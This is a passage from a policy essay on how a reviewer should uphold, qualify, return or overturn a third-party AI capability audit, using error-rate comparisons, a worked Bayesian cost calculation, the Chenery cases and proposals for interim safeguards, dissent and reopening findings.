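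Now suppose they reverse only 40 readings, all for patients on the new drug whose tumours the treating doctors had wrongly judged stable. Both groups now have 100 patients with growth, and the drug's apparent benefit is gone. Half as many disagreements changed the result because the errors were all in one group. Doctors who know which patients got the new drug could make errors like these without intending to, which is why the second reading is blinded.

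A clinical trial compares two groups, so errors that affect both equally tend to cancel. For the same reason, FrontierMath's rankings mostly held when its scores changed. A finding that a model is below a threshold compares one score with a fixed number, so errors in that score have nothing to cancel against. A trial result that held despite many disagreements about individual patients therefore gives a reviewer little assurance that a below-threshold finding would hold too.

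The central readers also depend on the treating doctor for their evidence. Trials often stop scanning a patient once the treating doctor reports growth, so a central reader who disagrees has no later scan to check. Similarly, if an AI auditor gives up on a task after a few failures, the reviewer has no later runs to read.

### What the rates are worth in an AI audit

None of these figures is the probability that an auditor's finding about a dangerous capability is wrong. The benchmark rates count faulty tasks, and whether those change a conclusion depends on how close the score was to the threshold. In the 50-task specimen, the model fell 11 tasks short of the threshold. At SWE-Bench Pro's rate of 30%, 15 of the 50 tasks would be broken, and the finding would be reversed only if at least 11 of those were successes wrongly marked as failures.

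The AI examples may also be worse than typical. OpenAI, Epoch and METR published corrections because they had found errors, and an organisation that rechecks its work and finds none has less reason to announce it. The financial rates have a different problem. PCAOB inspectors measure auditors against detailed standards, while two reviewers of the same AI audit could count different numbers of deficiencies because they expected different things of the auditor.

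The coding benchmarks are still the most relevant of these cases. OpenAI uses such scores to inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and hacking tests often rely on similar automatic grading. A reviewer who finds no faulty tasks in a large automated test should probably suspect that the review missed some before giving the auditor credit.

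### When both readers use the same file

Agreement between two readers is less reassuring if both worked from the same file. If each reader independently misses 30% of the flaws in an audit, together they will miss only 9%. But suppose 20% of the flaws leave no trace in the file, so neither reader can find them, and each reader independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but together they miss about 21%.

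Readers with a shared blind spot would also agree more often about whether a flaw is present, about 83% of the time compared with 58% for independent readers. High agreement can therefore be a sign that both readers lack the same evidence. The figures are invented, but any evidence missing from the file will have this kind of effect.

In SWE-Bench Pro, the AI agents and the engineers examined the same 286 flagged tasks, and their judgements overlapped in 74% of the fault categories that the agents had identified. This is decent evidence about the flagged tasks but not about the other 445, which neither group reviewed in depth, so any faults that the filter missed are still there.

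The later SWE-bench reviewers probably did better than the original three experts partly because they had new evidence. They knew which problems a strong model had repeatedly failed, and could ask whether the tests were to blame. They also had more people, so it is unclear how much the new evidence contributed. But having a second person read the same file would not have produced that evidence. A reviewer who can afford only one extra check will often learn more by running a stronger model on the tasks, or by having an expert solve a few without seeing the answer key, than by paying someone else to reread the auditor's transcripts.

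## Deciding whether to uphold, return or overturn

A careful reviewer will find something wrong with almost any audit, even if it is only a mislabelled log, so a fault alone is not enough reason to reject the result. The reviewer has to decide how much the fault matters to each finding and respond in proportion.

### Seven outcomes

The table lists the outcomes from mildest to most severe. Its examples come from the invented specimen, in which a model solved 14 of 50 hacking tasks and the threshold was 25.

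| Outcome | What the reviewer needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold | The finding survives the checks | The logs confirm that the software recorded 20 flags |
| Uphold with corrected reasons | Sound grounds that the reviewer can establish without the auditor | The auditor excluded a run for a bad reason, but the transcript shows that the flag had leaked |
| Qualify | Evidence that the finding holds only under narrower conditions | "Not reached" becomes "not reached with this harness and budget" |
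| Return for more work | A gap that the auditor could fill from its records | The auditor did not explain why it stopped raising the budget |
| Order a retest | A fault in the test that could change the conclusion, and a better test that could settle it | Three tasks had a broken tool and four ended in refusals |
| Withdraw | Reason to think the evidence is too weak to rely on | The auditor tried only one prompt |
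| Replace with the opposite | Positive evidence for the opposite conclusion | A new run solves 27 tasks, and replaying the attacks confirms them |

Withdrawing a finding is more severe than ordering a retest, but it takes much less work. The reviewer can do both, so that the finding stops counting immediately and the retest's results determine what replaces it.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes the closest published scheme. An oversight body would check the work of these organizations, which are the kind of auditor that California's SB 813 recognises. It would examine some engagements at random, along with high-consequence evaluations and any that had drawn credible complaints. It would then rate the work as accepted, accepted with specified corrections, or materially deficient.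 An auditor whose conclusion was unsupported would have to reanalyse the evidence or test again at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new assignments.

This scheme grades the auditor's work but cannot reverse a finding. Kalkar and colleagues regard findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do about them. The longer list is still useful, because a hospital that learns an audit was materially deficient needs to know whether it can rely on the finding "threshold not reached".

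Making a careless auditor pay is fair. But if the auditor made a reasonable choice that the reviewer merely doubts, the bill would give a small nonprofit a strong reason to fight every criticism. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a reserve, funded by fees on developers, to pay for replication and retesting. Neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The reserve would be a better source of money for honest disagreements.

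### Why withdrawing takes less evidence than reversing

A reviewer can withdraw a finding of "threshold not reached" if the audit does not support it, but needs separate evidence about the model to declare "threshold reached". If half the tasks in the specimen had broken tools, for example, the score of 14 would be almost useless as evidence of the model's hacking ability, but the broken tools would not show that the model is good at hacking.

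A calculation with invented inputs shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose one in ten models of this kind has crossed the threshold, and the audit catches 80% of those that have and wrongly flags 10% of those that have not. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have crossed, and the audit wrongly clears 20 of them. It correctly clears 810 of the other 900. So 20 of the 830 models with a "not reached" result, or about 2.4%, have crossed.

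Suppose the reviewer finds that the elicitation was poor and the audit would catch only 40% of real cases. It would then wrongly clear 60 models instead of 20, and the chance that a cleared model has crossed the threshold would rise to 60 in 870, or about 6.9%.

Whether 6.9% is too high depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that leaving safeguards off a model that needs them costs 20 times as much as putting them on a model that does not. If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed, going without safeguards has an expected cost of 20*p*, and adding them has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when

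*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 20) ≈ 4.8%.

The original finding was safely below this cut-off, and the corrected one is above it. The reviewer should therefore withdraw the finding, and can do so without a new test. However, the model is still about 93% likely to be below the threshold, so a reviewer who declared that the model had reached it would probably be wrong.

Even a retest might not justify that declaration. Suppose a second test is as good as the first was supposed to be, and its errors are independent of the first test's. If the second test clears the model, the chance of a crossing falls to about 1.6%, and the reviewer can reinstate the finding. If it flags the model, the chance rises only to about 37%. That is far more than enough to justify safeguards, but "reached" would still probably be wrong. If the testers cut the false-alarm rate to 1% by replaying each successful attack, a flag would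 raise the chance to about 86%. A reviewer who wants to reverse a finding should therefore look for evidence that rarely gives false alarms, such as a replayed attack.

### How fragile the numbers are

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the decision. The table shows the chance that a cleared model has crossed the threshold, still assuming that the audit wrongly flags 10% of models that have not crossed it.

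| Share of such models that have crossed | Audit catches 80% | Audit catches 60% | Audit catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 14.3% |

With a cut-off of 4.8%, every case in the top row passes, even the poor audit, and every case in the bottom row fails, even the good audit. How bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm matters just as much. If it is only 10 times as bad, the cut-off is 9.1% and the criticised finding stands. If it is 50 times as bad, the cut-off is 2.0% and the finding would have failed even before the review.

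The reviewer's criticism of the elicitation may also be wrong. If it has an even chance of being right, the audit's average catch rate is 60% and the result is 4.7%, just under the cut-off. So with these inputs, the reviewer needs to be slightly more than 50% sure of the criticism before withdrawing the finding.

This rule is useful because it makes people say what they disagree about. Someone who thinks the finding should stand has to argue that models rarely cross the threshold, that the audit was better than the reviewer believes, or that safeguards are expensive. But using the rule to make decisions automatically would be dangerous, because it is so sensitive and nobody knows how often models of a given kind cross a threshold. The reviewer can partly check the catch rate by running the auditor's test on a model already known to have the capability. Whoever is responsible for accepting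 the risk should set the cost ratio.

If the decision changes within the range of inputs that informed people find plausible, the reviewer should publish the range. In such a case I would usually expect withdrawal with a prompt retest to be the better choice, because

 a retest can restore a withdrawn finding within weeks, while harm from a misused model may be permanent.

### When the conclusion is right and the reasons are poor

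An auditor may reach a correct conclusion by a bad argument. Under American law, an appeal court must uphold a trial court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, but a court generally must not uphold a government agency that did the same.

The rule for agencies comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. Under the final plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The Commission accepted that the managers had bought honestly, openly and at a fair price, but refused to let them convert the shares because it believed the courts' principles of fairness forbade managers to trade while such plans were pending.

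The Supreme Court found that the courts had no such principle. The Commission then offered a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that its own long experience justified a strict rule. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it when making the order.

The two rules differ because of who can supply the missing reason. An appeal court can correct a legal argument itself, so sending the case back would waste time. But it cannot make a policy judgement that Congress gave to an agency, or find a fact that only a jury may find. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that courts also uphold legislation on grounds Congress never stated, which makes the strict treatment of agencies unusual.

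Sending the case back took a long time and changed nothing for the managers. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the Commission heard no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945, two years after the Supreme Court's decision. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the Commission again. In 1947 the case returned to the Supreme Court, where Justice Murphy wrote that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court sided with the Commission, almost six years after the original order.

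A reviewer of an AI audit can choose between the two rules by asking who can supply the missing reason. If the logs contain it, the reviewer should uphold the finding and correct the reasons. If the reason depends on something only the auditor saw, such as how the model behaved in an unrecorded session, the reviewer should return the finding to the auditor. METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion in May 2026, even though it found the argument inadequate, because it had its own test results.

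The corrected reasons should appear under the reviewer's name, because the developer may reuse the old ones. As METR pointed out, Anthropic's argument did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. If nobody had criticised the argument, Anthropic could have reused it for the next model without the outside evidence that had made up for its weaknesses.

A reviewer who can supply new reasons might use them to save a finding it favors, so the auditor and anyone who disputed the finding should see those reasons before the reviewer adopts them. But a reviewer should not return a finding just because the auditor explained it clumsily. In *Chenery*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it was not asking the Commission to justify itself with artistic refinement.

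### The auditor's right to reply

Before publishing anything harsher than a correction, the reviewer should send the auditor the provisional outcome, the run numbers behind it and any recalculated scores. These details let the auditor respond to a specific claim, such as "runs 12, 19 and 31 were successes", rather than a charge too vague to answer, such as "the scoring was unreliable".

If the auditor points out a factual error, the reviewer should correct it. New evidence needs more care. A transcript that appears only after the criticism may well be genuine, but it was not in the file the reviewer randomly sampled. The reviewer should therefore ask where it came from and whether others are missing. If the auditor repairs a faulty harness and reruns the test, the reviewer should also check that the repair hasn't broken tasks that worked before. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same check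 after a developer fixes a fault in its system.

Replies can also lead to better evidence. METR and Redwood Research made their extra visits to OpenAI partly to address limitations in earlier versions of their report, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

The remaining disagreements will be about judgement, and more correspondence is unlikely to settle them. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed findings to a panel of qualified auditors that took no part in the original evaluation. The developer should not answer on the auditor's behalf, because it may welcome a careless finding.

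### Safeguards while the question is open

A review can take weeks, and the model may already have millions of users. According to NPR, developers can respond to a worrying evaluation by making the model decline certain tasks or by postponing its release. If the model is already on sale, the developer can also monitor the disputed uses more closely or restrict them to vetted customers.

The cheapest of these measures may be worth taking even if the finding is probably right. Suppose, with the same invented costs as before, that a filter on hacking requests costs a fifth as much as full safeguards and prevents 80% of the harm. The filter is then worth having if the chance of a crossing is above about 1.2%. Under the original finding that chance was 2.4%, which would already have justified the filter.

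Most reviewers cannot order a developer to do anything, so the parties should agree on interim measures in advance. The contract could require the developer to switch on named safeguards as soon as the reviewer withdraws a finding or orders a retest, and to keep them on until the retest is complete. The reviewer also needs a deadline, or it could restrict a product indefinitely by working slowly. These measures don't help once the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, because it cannot take them back, so a second review of such a model has to come before the release.

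A developer may fix a problem before anyone has had time to dispute the finding. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. A reviewer should still record the original fault, because it affects how far to trust any earlier finding that relied on the monitoring.

### Dissent and deadlock

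If the auditor and reviewer still disagree, they should record the disagreement, as Charnock et al. and Kalkar et al. both suggest. A useful dissent includes the disputed finding, the evidence, and what result would change the dissenter's mind. Readers learn very little from a bare statement that the auditor "stands by its work."

Readers also need to see what changed during the argument. When METR updated its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it explained the differences in an appendix and promised a further review if changes to Anthropic's final text affected METR's opinion. A dissent also has little value if someone can block its publication. METR says its pilot agreements for the Frontier Risk Report gave the four developers no right to approve the industry-level publication.

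Publishing both views informs the public, but someone still has to decide whether the model needs safeguards. Charnock and colleagues propose taking serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and finally to a government body if the others fail to act. They acknowledge that the employee may have reasons to play down bad news, and that a board helps only if it is independent and can compel action. The prospect of a report to the government may also discourage developers from inviting evaluators in.

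A government body is not necessarily neutral either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. A developer or auditor who loses a dispute could reasonably wonder whether the decision was made on technical grounds, though the request does not show that anyone has interfered with a test.

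A panel of outside experts would be better for technical disputes, provided neither side chooses all its members. Kalkar and colleagues would give a separate arbitrator binding power over disputes about access to information, which is sensible because a panel can do little without the evidence. However, they note that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

The most important term to settle is what happens if nobody decides whether to uphold, return or overturn the auditor's finding. If the finding stands during a deadlock, a developer with a favourable finding gains from every delay. If the finding lapses and the interim safeguards stay on, the developer has a reason to hand over records quickly. The second rule is better for findings that a model is below a threshold. A reviewer could abuse this rule by never accepting any answer, so the agreement should require the reviewer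 to give the panel written reasons by a fixed date or drop the objection.

### Whether developers act on findings

Even an undisputed finding may have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence of responses to outside evaluations. It examined 1,120 findings from 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

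For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

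Outsiders could verify a proper response to only 25 of the 179 findings. This doesn't mean that developers ignored the other 86%, because the definition counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. Developers have reasons to say little about a fix, since a detailed announcement could help attackers or embarrass the company. But for a customer deciding whether to trust a model, an undocumented fix is not much better than none.

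The Belfer Center study concludes that formal mechanisms for response, remediation and follow-up could make developers act more consistently. Charnock and colleagues similarly want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, with a plan and timeline, and to explain why they reject the others. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so they are not independent support for the idea, but the remedy still fits the problem. A reviewer who withdraws a finding should specify what the developer needs to do, who is responsible and by when, and should later check whether it was done. Otherwise the withdrawal, like many findings, may have no visible result.

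### Closing and reopening a finding

There are good reasons to close a finding after one audit, one review and one reply. The developer needs a settled answer, further reviews could let people shop for a friendly reviewer, and each new review takes scarce experts away from models that nobody has examined.

The arguments for finality are much weaker when the evidence is new. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blog post about the document of that name, the company revised an earlier judgement about known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. It had disclosed that a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Nobody reviewing the earlier judgement on paper could have allowed for a gap that Anthropic itself didn't know about. Keeping the old finding would have meant relying on a safeguard that had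 not worked as described.

Some events should reopen a finding automatically. Charnock and colleagues list major increases in capability, more computing power or new tools for the model, changes to monitoring or permissions, serious incidents, and evidence that a safety control has failed. In October 2026, for example, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Reviewers should re-examine any earlier finding that depended on that system. Often only the developer can tell when such an event has happened, so the contract should require the developer to inform the auditor and the reviewer.

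For other new evidence, the reviewer can ask whether it might push the finding across the cut-off. In the worked example, the original chance of 2.4% would rise above the 4.8% cut-off if the new evidence were just over twice as likely to appear with a model that had crossed the threshold as with one that had not. A single credible report of a successful attack could easily be that strong. A finding that started at 1.2% would need evidence about twice as strong. Findings that only just passed should therefore be the easiest to reopen, and the reviewer should record how close each finding was to the cut-off.

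Developers should be able to reopen findings too. If a faulty test led a developer to add expensive safeguards to a model, a better test is a fair reason to remove them, but the developer should have to disclose every test it ran, not only the favorable one. Reopening a finding should not automatically count against the auditor. An auditor who missed evidence in its own file made a mistake, but one whose finding was overturned because someone built a better harness a year later may have done excellent work. If both lose their reputations, auditors will have a strong incentive to oppose every new test of an old finding.
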